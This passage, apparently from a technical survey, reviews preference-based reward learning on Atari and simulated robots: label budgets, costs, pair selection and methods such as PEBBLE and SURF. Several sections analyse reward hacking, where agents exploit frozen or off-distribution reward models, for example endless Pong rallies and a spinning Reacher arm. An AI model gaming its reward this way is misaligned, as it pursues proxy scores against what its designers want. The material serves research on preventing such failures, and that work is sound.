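The scores are not comparable with those from 2017 and 2018, because the quality of the recorded play limits what an agent can learn, but the pattern is similar. Agents trained on the learned reward came close to those trained on the true reward in Enduro, fell short in Q\*bert, and failed almost completely in Breakout. The agent's own exploration can't explain the failure in Breakout, since all agents learned from the same recordings. The problem must have been in the learned reward or how the algorithm used it. Labels from people gave a much better result in Breakout, so the recordings contained enough information to do better.

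Pong is the only game where agents trained on the learned reward outscored agents trained on the true reward in both *Uni-RLHF* and the 2018 comparisons. The lead in *Uni-RLHF* is four points, which isn't statistically significant with three runs on each side, and the other leads come from comparing separate studies. Still, rewarding the agent before a point is scored could plausibly help in Pong. Rahtz noticed that his reward model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the oracle gave credit only for points.

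## How few labels were enough?

Agents learned to win at Pong by about 20 points with 3,300 oracle labels or fewer. In Breakout, agents trained on 6,800 labels still scored far below those trained on the true reward. The number of labels needed depends on the game, the learning algorithm and the clips the oracle compares. In some games, more labels did not help.

### Less than one percent of the play

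Christiano and colleagues claimed that their agents learned from feedback on less than 1 percent of their interactions with the environment. This is easy to check on Atari, where each label covers two clips of 25 steps and each run lasts 50 million steps, or 926 hours of play. The table shows the percentage for 5,500 labels, the larger of the two counts from 2017, and for the four counts that Ibarz and colleagues used in 2018.

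| Labels | Steps in the labelled clips | Share of all steps | Length of the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 340,000 | 0.68% | 6.3 hours |
| 5,500 | 275,000 | 0.55% | 5.1 hours |
| 3,400 | 170,000 | 0.34% | 3.1 hours |
| 1,700 | 85,000 | 0.17% | 1.6 hours |
| 1,133 | 56,650 | 0.11% | 1.0 hour |

These are upper limits, since some of the clips may overlap.

The percentage of the agent's experience that the judge sees depends as much on how long the agent trains as on how many clips the judge compares. For the Walker-walk and Cheetah-run experiments in *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues collected 1,400 labels in ten sessions, one every 20,000 steps. Each label covers two 50-step clips, so the judge sees as many as 140,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps the agent plays over those sessions. This share is far above 1 percent because the agent trains for far fewer steps, not because the judge compares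 more clips.

### What the labels cost

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. The machine rented for $700 a month, so a day of training cost about $25.

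"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Halving the 5,000 labels would lower the total cost from $61 to $43, and even if labels were free, computing would still cost $25. This holds only as long as labels are quick and cheap. If each comparison took an expert five minutes at $50 an hour, 5,000 labels would cost about $21,000, and the cost of computing would hardly matter.

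Christiano and colleagues also wrote that a separate reward model reduces the amount of interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. They do not show the calculation, and the factor depends on what one counts. With 5,500 labels, a person watches about 5 hours of clips instead of 926 hours of play, or about 180 times less. The person gives one answer for about every 9,000 steps, so the claimed factor of roughly 1,000 falls between the one for viewing time and the one for answers.

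### From 6,800 labels to 1,133

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on the full schedule of 6,800 labels and on schedules with half, a quarter and a sixth as many. They cut the initial batch in proportion, from 500 labels on the full schedule to 83 on the smallest. At their estimate of 750 labels an hour, the full schedule would take a person about nine hours and the smallest about an hour and a half.

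The table shows what happened to the game score as the number of labels rose.

| Game | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | High on every schedule | High on every schedule |
| Enduro | Rose | Did not rise |
| BeamRider | Peaked with few labels, then fell | Rose |
| Q\*bert | Fell from 7,800 to 5,800 between 3,400 and 6,800 labels | Rose |
| Hero | Flat | Rose |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | No progress on any schedule | Rose |
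| Breakout, Seaquest | No clear trend | No clear trend |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, extra labels helped only once demonstrations had led the agent to some rewards. In Enduro, extra labels did not make up for the harm from the demonstrations.

The declines in BeamRider and Q\*bert are odd, since additional correct labels should produce a better reward model. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain them. Each average comes from three runs, so a drop from 4,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider could easily be luck. Extra labels can help in Q\*bert. In the 2017 study, which used a different learning algorithm, the score rose from 5,000 to 13,000 when the number of labels increased from 3,300 to 5,500.

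Demonstrations saved more human time than they took to record. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that one judge provides only a few hundred bits of information an hour, and that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and the shortest labelling schedule outscored agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The recorded expert games last about 84 minutes in total, so if a person had given the labels, about three hours of demonstrating and labelling would have produced a higher score than nine hours of labelling alone.

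Ibarz and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that 0 stands for random play and 1 for the best result any setup reached in each game. On this scale, agents with 3,400 labels plus demonstrations and automatic labels scored higher in their worst game than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations scored in their median game.

### How much behaviour should one label cover?

Another way to save labels is to learn more from each one. Christiano and colleagues tested this by removing or replacing parts of their method, mostly one at a time. They used 700 oracle labels and five runs on the MuJoCo robots, and 5,500 labels and three runs on Atari.

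Some robots did worse with single steps than with clips, but their single-step labels also covered far less behaviour. A set of 700 labels covers 1,400 steps if it compares single steps, but between 21,000 and 84,000 if it compares clips. Lee and colleagues also found that longer clips worked better than single steps when they tested PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk. Christiano and colleagues did not try single steps on Atari, where the reward model needs several frames in a row.

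Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Each label is a single answer however long the clips are, and neighbouring frames look much alike.

Human judges needed a while to understand the situation in a very short clip. For longer clips, their answer time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clips for which this held. Shorter clips would have saved little time, and longer ones would have taken more time for each extra bit of information.

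The oracle compares clips instantly however long they are, so a study that counts only oracle labels can lower the count by using longer clips. In experiments by Akrour and colleagues, the judge ranked whole runs, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that line of work, but estimated that theirs took less than ten times as much human time.

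Labels that gave each clip's exact total reward were more detailed than comparisons, but they worked much worse on the MuJoCo robot tasks and no better overall on Atari.

### Which pairs are worth labelling?

To save labels, the 2017 method sent the oracle the pairs on which its three reward models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice on Atari.

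Later papers sometimes overlook this. *RENEW* (2026) cites the 2017 study in support of a well-established finding that actively choosing pairs saves labels. Its own experiments do support active choice, but they use comparisons to teach a network how puzzles and mazes respond to actions, not what to reward. With 100,000 labels, choosing pairs by disagreement roughly halved the final prediction error on a 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle.

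On simulated robots, the benefit of choosing pairs by uncertainty seems to depend on how hard the task is. In the PEBBLE experiments, this method beat random choice on Quadruped-walk but made no difference on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run. On the robot-arm tasks, it made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window but generally helped on the others.

In their *B-Pref* experiments, Lee and colleagues tested more ways to choose pairs on Quadruped-walk. Pairs that the reward model was unsure about again worked best, even though the oracle declared more ties among them. A tie on such a pair can evidently be more useful than a clear preference on an easy one. Choosing clips that differed as much as possible from each other worked no better than choosing at random, and it took longer. On several tasks, asking for more of the labels early or late in training brought no big gain over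 spreading them evenly.

Disagreement among the three reward models may be a poor guide to which pairs to label. The models learn from overlapping samples of the same labels, so they can all make the same error, and the pair then stays unlabelled. They can also disagree about strange clips that the agent will never produce again.

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with only one reward model. These agents had to use random pairs, because choosing pairs by disagreement between models requires more than one. The ensemble's own contribution must therefore be measured against agents that kept the ensemble but also used random pairs. In another test, the researchers removed the penalty on large weights and relied on dropout alone to prevent memorisation. They plotted the results of both tests but drew no conclusion from them in the text, and averages over three or five runs would not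 reveal small effects. An ensemble is not essential, however, since Rahtz's Pong agent and all the agents in the 2018 study learned with a single reward model.

### How later methods saved labels

Researchers have developed most of the later label-saving methods on simulated robots, where training is cheaper than on Atari.

PEBBLE needs fewer labels because it reuses the agent's past experience, recalculating the rewards whenever the reward model changes. In the 2017 method, the agent discards its experience after each update, so it needs a lot of new experience to adapt to a changed reward model. With PEBBLE, each batch of labels can change the agent's behaviour sooner, so the next clips show it performing better. Recalculating the rewards significantly improved results on Quadruped-walk with 1,400 labels.

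PEBBLE's exploration phase gives the judge more varied clips. It also helped on Quadruped-walk and Walker-walk when Lee and colleagues added it to their version of the 2017 method, so its benefit does not depend on reusing old play.

They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 50 labels from people. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 in 2017. Neither study could score the backflips, so it is unclear whether the two robots did them equally well.

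Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. A pseudo-label is the reward model's own prediction, which the method treats as if it were an answer from the judge:

1. A program draws pairs of clips from the agent's stored play that the judge has not labelled.
2. The reward model predicts the better clip in each pair.
3. The program keeps a pair only if the predicted probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks, and discards the rest.
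4. The reward model trains on these predictions together with the real labels.

A threshold of 0.99 means that one clip's total learned reward must be at least 4.6 higher than the other's, so only clear cases get pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels contain no new information about the task, but Park and colleagues say they help by making the reward model more confident about unlabelled clips. Training on them can also reinforce the model's confident mistakes. On Walker-walk, results got worse when Park and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.95.

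SURF also trims the clips at random and keeps the label, assuming that a slightly shorter or shifted clip would get the same label. Both clips in a pair stay the same length because the formula compares their total predicted rewards. The assumption is reasonable for a walking robot that earns reward at every step, but it would be riskier in Pong, where trimming a few steps could remove the only point in the clip.

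On the window-opening task, SURF with 400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with the same number fell far short. SURF matched this SAC baseline on four of six robot-arm tasks. Park and colleagues tested SURF on Walker-walk with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, and its gains over PEBBLE were largest with 50 and 100. Each result is an average over five runs.

Ibarz and colleagues tried a different technique for learning from unlabelled play on Atari in 2018. It hardly reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. They suspected that either the technique did not suit Atari screens or the rewards did not change smoothly enough with the image. On Walker-walk, an agent that saw only images did about as well with SURF and 200 labels as with the true reward, so learning from pixels is not an obstacle in itself, but Atari's abrupt rewards remain a plausible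 explanation.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced QPA, which picks pairs of clips for labelling from the agent's recent behaviour and gives recent experience more weight when training the agent. When an agent's old play is stored, many of the stored clips show behaviour it has since abandoned. The reward model's predictions for these clips may be very uncertain, but labelling them does little to help the agent choose its next actions. The 2017 method never had this problem because its clips always came from current play, but this approach required far more play.

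### Why label counts are hard to compare

The studies use different tasks and clip lengths, so fewer labels do not always mean less feedback. The table shows the number of labels multiplied by the total number of steps in both clips.

| Experiment | Labels | Steps per clip | Steps in the labelled clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 2017 | 700 | 15–60 | 21,000–84,000 |
| Atari, 2017 | 5,500 | 25 | 275,000 |
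| *PEBBLE*, Control Suite | 1,400 | 50 | 140,000 |
| *PEBBLE*, robot arms | 2,500–50,000 | 10 | 50,000–1,000,000 |
| *B-Pref*, Control Suite | 500–2,000 | 50 | 50,000–200,000 |
| *B-Pref*, robot arms | 10,000–20,000 | 25 | 500,000–1,000,000 |

Not all experiments since 2017 have used fewer labels. Lee and colleagues used up to 50,000 for the robot-arm tasks of sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer. At 750 labels an hour, a person would need about 67 hours to give that many.

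Clip length also affects comparisons between methods. Park and colleagues point out that PEBBLE originally needed 2,500 labels to learn to open the window, about six times as many as SURF. But PEBBLE's labels were for clips of only 10 steps, so the ratio may overstate how much less labeling SURF needs if SURF used longer clips. Their direct comparison, which gave both methods 400 labels, is better evidence.

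Steps aren't a perfect measure either. One step of Atari is a fifteenth of a second of play, but the length of a step in the robot tasks varies from task to task. A hundred steps of a robot standing still are also less useful for training the reward model than a hundred steps of it walking and falling.

### Small budgets in 2026

Some recent experiments use far fewer labels. *PAWS* (2026) compares methods on robot-arm tasks with 50 and 500 labels. Its clips come from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, though, so the labels don't have to cover new behaviour that the agent produces during training. The labels are also based on which clip's actions a well-trained policy would have been more likely to choose, not on the true reward.

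*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) used labels from an AI model that can interpret images. On four robot-arm tasks, agents learned worst with 5 labels per batch, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results. The researchers chose 20, half as many as an earlier method used. They used the labels only for reward shaping, which adds guidance to an existing reward, so their result doesn't show how many labels an agent needs when it has no other reward.

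A method that saves labels on one robot may not save them on another. Park and colleagues found that SURF outperformed PEBBLE on every robot task they tried, and the QPA paper also reported large savings on both Control Suite and robot-arm tasks. Yet when Kharyal and colleagues gave all three methods the same number of labels, PEBBLE outperformed SURF and QPA on Quadruped-run.

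## What happened when the labels stopped coming?

All the results so far come from agents that kept getting new labels as they trained. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. also trained agents on reward models that received no further labels. In both studies, some of these agents earned high learned reward while playing badly.

The two failures have different explanations, because the reward models had learned from very different clips. Other work still often cites the experiments together. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that proposes using learned rewards to make AI systems do what their users want, cites both papers for the claim that agents exploit frozen reward models.

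| | Start-only labelling, 2017 | Frozen reward model, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Simulated robots and Atari | Nine Atari games |
| Clips the oracle compared | Play by an untrained policy | Play from every stage of a successful run |
| Labels | 700 on the robots, about 5,000 on Atari | 6,800 |
| Agent | Begins training after the last label | Starts from scratch on the finished reward model |

### Labels from an untrained agent only

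Christiano and colleagues made several changes to their method to see which parts mattered. In one, they collected all the labels at the start of training. The agents received about as many labels as usual, but every label was for a pair of clips from an untrained policy. In a normal Atari run with 5,500 labels, only the first 500 are for such clips.

The agents did poorly. Christiano and colleagues plotted a learning curve for each task but gave no final scores and described only Pong in the text. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

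A shortage of labels can't explain this, because agents with 3,300 labels spread over training won at Pong by about 20 points. Christiano and colleagues blame the change in the agent's behaviour during training. A reward model fitted to an untrained agent's clips captures only the part of the true reward that matters in those clips, and an agent that maximises this part can behave bizarrely. This explanation fits Pong well, but they don't test it separately in either version of the paper, and the conference version includes the rally but not the explanation.

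### How an endless rally becomes the best strategy

The opponent in Pong follows the ball. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) measured a correlation of 0.84 between the opponent's position and the ball's in ten games of random play. A player who moves at random therefore loses nearly every point.

The following numbers are invented, but they show what this does to the labels. Suppose half of the untrained agent's clips contain a lost point, 1 percent contain a won point, and the rest contain neither. If the oracle compares 5,000 random pairs, it will on average give these labels:

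| Pair | Number of labels | What they teach about winning |
|---|---|---|
| Lost point and no point | 2,450 | Nothing |
| Same result in both clips (tie) | 2,451 | Almost nothing |
| Won point and lost point | 50 | Nothing, if the reward model already penalises losing |
| Won point and no point | 49 | Winning a point is better than carrying on the rally |

Only 49 labels, or 1 percent, require the reward model to give any reward for winning. Each of the three reward models trains on a random sample that includes about 31 of them. A reward model that penalises lost points but treats won points like ordinary play would have a loss about 2 percent above the minimum. The penalty on large weights could easily outweigh the reduction in loss from learning to distinguish won points from ordinary play.

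If the reward model ends up giving −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, it ranks three ways of playing as follows:

| Play | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 0–21 | −21 | −21 |
| Wins 21–5 | 16 | −5 |
| Rallies without end | 0 | 0 |

An endless rally earns more learned reward than a 21–5 win, because the winner still concedes five points. A 21–0 win would earn the same as the rally, but the agent has no incentive to pursue it, since scoring a point earns nothing and each new serve brings another chance to lose one. Once the agent has found a cycle of returns that never fails, changing its play can't raise the learned reward and may lower it.

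Learning not to lose is still a sensible first step. *Learning Rules from Rewards* added 0.1 to its agent's reward at every time step to encourage it to play for as long as possible. But that agent also received the game's own reward for winning points.

With online labelling, the comparisons change as the agent improves. Suppose the agent loses a point in 5 percent of its clips, wins one in another 5 percent, and does neither in the rest. Among pairs where one clip is clearly better, about half then compare a won point with no point, up from 2 percent under random play. The labels therefore start to show the value of winning points at about the time the agent becomes able to win them.

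In Pong, the oracle labels two clips of uneventful rallying as a tie. If an agent had already settled into a perfect rally, new labels would not improve its reward model until the agent won or lost a point through random variation. Online labels probably help in Pong mainly by arriving before the agent gets stuck.

The same problem can arise with the robots. An untrained robot mostly twitches and falls over, so its clips can't show whether the reward model would score a fast run correctly.

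### A finished reward model and a new agent

The reward models in the 2018 test were trained on much better data. For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run with 6,800 labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They compared the new agent's scores after 50 million steps with those from online labelling.

The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, even though they had the finished reward model from their first step, while the original agents began with a crude one that changed 500 times during training. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that training the agent and the reward model together is not a problem in itself.

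In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Ibarz and colleagues plotted one training run for each game. In these runs, the learned return rose dramatically and the game score collapsed, because the agent had found ways to collect learned reward while scoring few or no points.

This is more striking because each reward model came from the best of three runs, while the scores for online labelling are averages over all three, so any advantage should have gone to the new agents.

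On a task without a score, the learned return would have been the only training curve to look at, and it would have shown steady progress despite the collapse. A conference reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues pointed out that an agent always tries to maximise its reward function, so high returns may be meaningless if that function is wrong.

The paper reports no such collapse in the other six games, so freezing the reward model did not always lead to exploitation. The three failures were in the games hardest to explore, and two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, also produced a large share of ties.

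### Reward at the wrong moment

Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of the exploitation to small timing errors that were visible in their plots over 25 steps but mostly not over 1,000.

In an invented maze game, the player gets 100 points for picking up a key. In all the labelled clips where the player walks right up to the key, the player also takes it. The reward model can then fit the labels equally well by rewarding the approach or the pickup. Suppose it gives 1 for the approach and nothing for the pickup.

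| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walks up to the key and takes it | 100 | 1 |
| Walks up to the key and backs away, ten times | 0 | 10 |

As long as the agent takes the key every time, the learned reward tracks the score and the mistake doesn't show. The mistake matters only once an agent learns to approach the key repeatedly, which requires leaving the key in place.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward matched the score on the most successful agent's play, yet a new agent could exploit a frozen reward model. The agent that trained alongside the reward model may never have exploited it, which could explain the difference.

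### How new labels close the loophole

In the example, the agent's new habit would soon appear in clips sent to the oracle. The agent earns no points in a clip where it approaches the key and backs away, so the oracle would label that clip a tie with one of the agent wandering elsewhere. The reward model, which gives the approach a reward of 1, would have predicted a 73 percent chance that the oracle would prefer the first clip. Training on the tie would lower the reward the model gives the approach.

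Other labels still rank clips with a pickup above clips without one. To fit both kinds of label, the reward model has to move the reward from the approach to the pickup. It could not have learned this from the earlier clips, because the approach and the pickup always occurred together.

Ibarz and colleagues give a similar account, in which the judge can mark down an exploit as soon as it makes up a significant part of the agent's behaviour. They compare this to adversarial training, in which researchers train a network on inputs chosen to make it fail. Here the agent finds those inputs by maximising the learned reward.

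With online labelling, the model is still frozen between updates, but for much shorter periods. In 2018, each period lasted 100,000 steps, or a little under two hours of play, before new labels could correct an exploit. In the frozen-model test, the model stayed frozen for 500 times as long.

The correction depends on which clips are paired. Two clips that show the same exploit to the same degree have equal true reward and equal learned reward, so the label is a tie that the reward model already predicts. The model learns more when only one clip shows the exploit. If the exploit appears in half of the agent's clips, half of all random pairs are like this, but if it appears in 5 percent or 95 percent of the clips, fewer than 10 percent are.

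Near the end of training, the oracle labels only about five pairs per round, so a new exploit that appears in 5 percent of clips would produce a useful pair about once every two rounds. The reward model trains on each label about 15 times per round, but it also trains on thousands of older labels. An exploit that the agent finds late in training should therefore take longer to correct than one it finds early. The assumption that 10 percent of labels are random could slow the correction further.

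### Does online labelling prevent exploitation?

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when the labels had stopped. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games".

"Preventing" is too strong, since in some runs with online labelling the game score still dropped for a while as the learned reward went up, especially when some labels were wrong. Online labels evidently let agents recover from this exploitation, but did not always stop it from starting. On a task without a score, someone who stopped training during one of these drops would end up with a bad agent and a higher learned reward than before the drop.

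The conclusion also relies on the oracle more than the phrase about a person in the loop suggests. The oracle counts the points in each clip, so unlike a person, it can't mistake an exploit for good play. In the experiments with human labels, contractors got 5 to 10 percent of their comparisons wrong. They also seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. People were still labelling clips, but more labels won't fix the problem if they keep rewarding the wrong behaviour.

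People also label more slowly than the oracle. The contractors' labels arrived only about every 12 rounds, so a loophole could last about 12 times as long before anyone could correct it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommends online feedback for the same reason as Ibarz and colleagues, but warns that giving it in time could be too expensive. It suggests that the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, for instance by estimating how uncertain it is about the reward. This would help only if the reward model were uncertain about the behavior it wrongly rewards. In the example with the key, the model might reward approaching the key with little uncertainty, because every label so far had supported doing so.

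The collapses are also thinly documented, with only one run per game. That shows exploitation can happen, but not how often, or whether a second agent trained on the same reward model would find the same loophole.

The frozen-model test also made two changes at once. It stopped the labels and trained a new agent from scratch. While the first agent trained, new labels on its behavior kept correcting the reward model in the situations that agent reached. A new agent makes different random moves and may reach situations that the first one never did. So the test doesn't show whether the original agent would have started exploiting the reward model if it had kept training without labels.

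Two further runs per game could separate these explanations. One would continue training the original agent on the frozen reward model. The other would train a new agent, starting with the finished reward model, while the oracle kept labelling the new agent's clips. Ibarz and colleagues report neither run. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) later studied learned rewards that fail to train new agents from scratch. They found that how badly these rewards fail can depend on the reward model's design and the behaviour it was trained on.

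A learned reward can also work for agents other than the one it was learned with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed reward functions for three simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing blood glucose and responding to a pandemic. Agents trained from scratch on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance on all three. On the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.

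The paper therefore recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps used to correct the reward. This is sensible advice, but it would not have prevented the collapses on Atari. The agents that collapsed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had trained for 50 million steps, the same number as the agents that trained alongside the reward models.

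## Why can a reward model that predicts comparisons well still be exploited?

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. Both sets come from the same source, so the test measures how well the model ranks behaviour like that in the training data. But an agent that trains on the learned reward changes its behaviour and can end up in situations that neither set contains. This distribution shift explains the endless rally in Pong, and probably the collapses that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models.

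### How a small error takes over

Suppose a robot arm should hold its tip on a target. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, which ranges from 0 to 1. The arm's speed also ranges from 0 to 1 in the labelled data, and by chance the faster arms did slightly better. The reward model fits the labels with the formula

learned reward = −distance + 0.05 × speed.

The speed term is a mistake, but it barely lowers test accuracy. If distance and speed are independent and uniformly distributed in the test data, the formula ranks about 98 percent of pairs of single timesteps correctly. It misranks a pair only when the two distances are almost equal.

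| Behaviour | Distance | Speed | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves around halfway there | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.475 |
| Spins far from the target | 1 | 40 | −1 | 1 |

The last row lies far outside the data. An agent gets there in a few steps:

1. Many reward functions fit the labels about equally well. They agree on the recorded behaviour and differ elsewhere, and the labels do not determine which one the network learns.
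2. The agent tries variations on its behaviour, and some of them leave the recorded range. Here it moves slightly faster than any arm in the data.
3. If the learned reward there is too low, the agent turns back. If it is too high, reinforcement learning makes the new behaviour more common, and the agent goes further in the same direction.
4. The true reward falls, but no new label corrects the reward model.

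An agent can exploit a reward model even when the model's errors are unbiased. Suppose 100 unfamiliar situations are all equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The model will then overrate the situation with the highest learned reward by about 2.5 on average, and the agent is trained to reach that situation.

Test accuracy depends little on situations that are rare in the test data. If one test clip in a thousand contains a fast-spinning arm, at most 0.2 percent of the test pairs contain one. A reward model that is completely wrong about spinning therefore loses at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, but an agent that always spins gets a wrong reward at every step. Adding more test pairs from the same source would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but errors about spinning would still barely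 affect it.

### 97 percent accuracy, 10 percent success

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found almost exactly this failure in experiments with Reacher, one of the 2017 robot tasks, and two tasks in which a simulated robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm.

For each task, a policy trained on the true reward acted at random on a share of its steps that ranged from none to all. This produced 324 complete episodes, from expert to random behaviour. A synthetic oracle compared every pair, which gave 52,326 labels. New agents then trained for a million steps on a reward model fitted to these labels. The table shows averages over three runs.

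| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents did what the reward models rewarded, so a poor learning algorithm can't explain these results. On all three tasks, the worse agent earned the higher learned reward. On Reacher, the failing agent earned a learned return of 45, while the agent trained on the true reward would have earned only 3.4 from the same reward model.

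On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target, but it gave a small positive reward for speed because speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the training runs. Among other faults, it rewarded the force at one of the arm's two joints, although the true reward penalises force at both.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model learned to reward a position further back. Both rewards rise as the spoon approaches from the front, but the learned reward keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the scratching task, the robot kept its tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm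 in circles.

The training data contained expert runs, so it showed the right behaviour on every task, but it had too few examples of the particular wrong behaviour that the agents later found. Acting at random for part of a run produces clumsy reaching and spilled food, but rarely a sustained spin.

The labels are also largely redundant. All 52,326 follow from one ranking of 324 runs, which contains about 2,200 bits of information, as much as 2,200 yes-or-no answers.

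Tien and colleagues also tried smaller sets of 780 and 7,140 labels. More data helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 6 to 44 to 60 percent. On Reacher, success rose only from 4 to 5 to 10 percent, and the true return fell from −13 with the smallest set to −43 with the largest, even though test accuracy improved.

These Reacher results are surprising given the near match that Christiano and colleagues reported with only 700 labels. Their labels arrived throughout training, so if the arm had started to spin, the next clips would have shown it and lost their comparisons. The two studies also differ in clip length, reward model inputs and the number of reward models, so the timing of the labels may not fully explain the different results.

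### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and missing information

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the forces at the joints, but the reward model also received the joint angles, their speeds and the position of the target. The speeds made it possible for the model to reward spinning. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the agents did much better, and performance improved almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed.

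Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the reward model misused an input it needs, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

Two changes to how the simulated judge labelled pairs made the trained agents far worse, even though the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. In one test, the judge made mistakes as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts and mislabelled less than 3 percent of the pairs. In the other, it skipped every pair in which both runs were poor.

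The judge who skipped pairs made no mistakes, but the reward model had fewer comparisons between different kinds of bad behaviour. This suggests that such comparisons matter even when both behaviours are unwanted. The oracle in the 2017 and 2018 experiments labelled every pair it received.

In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward model while the labels still depended on it. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent when the food was visible to the reward model. The 97 percent is much higher than the 60 percent in the main experiment, so the two set-ups must also differ in some other way.

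An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 percent of attempts without seeing the food, since a policy can learn a careful movement that keeps food on the spoon. But the reward model needs information about the food to tell a full spoon from an empty one.

Scratching was difficult for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the inputs needed to determine this, but it still failed with more data, a larger network, error-free labels and no irrelevant inputs. Adding a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched sharply improved performance. The researchers suspect that the network learned simple correlations that held throughout a run instead of a rule that combines several conditions.

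### Did the agents leave the training data?

To check whether distribution shift was responsible, Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure the distance between the learned and true rewards, first on the reward model's training runs and then on the runs of agents trained with that model. EPIC ignores differences that can't change the best policy, such as scale. Lower values mean closer agreement.

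| Comparison | Reward model | Distance on training runs | Distance on the agent's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of network | Smaller | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Size of network | Larger | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels in the feeding task | Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels in the feeding task | Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both comparisons, the reward model that was closer to the true reward on the training runs was further from it on the agent's runs, so selecting a model by its fit on the training runs would have meant picking the worse one each time.

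The researchers also estimated how much the agents' behaviour differed from the training runs using KL divergence, which is zero for identical behaviour and grows with the difference. In the feeding task, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model's inputs included the food and 45.7 when they did not. In the scratching task, adding the input for a completed scratch lowered the divergence from 15.6 to 8.6.

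Other results do not fit this pattern. Removing the irrelevant inputs in the feeding task raised the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0, and noisy labels lowered it slightly on Reacher with the largest data set. Behaviour that differs from the training data is evidently not harmful in itself. An agent that finds a better way to do the task also behaves differently, and the learned reward may happen to be correct for that behaviour. Exploitation requires both a change in behaviour and a reward model that overrates the new behaviour.

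### A better agent can leave behind a worse reward model

McKinney and colleagues found a different gap in the data. They trained agents on the simulated robot HalfCheetah with online labelling, then froze each reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. They kept the number of labels the same but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each, or 50 in all.

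More training between labels made the original agents better but the new agents worse. According to the researchers, an agent that trains longer between labels gets good sooner, so most of its labelled clips show fast running. In the data they examined, the 8-million-step clips were concentrated at high true rewards, while the 1-million-step clips covered the whole range. A reward model fitted mainly to good running may rank two fast gaits correctly but give poor guidance to a new agent that can't run yet. This doesn't affect the original agent because it has already learned to run.

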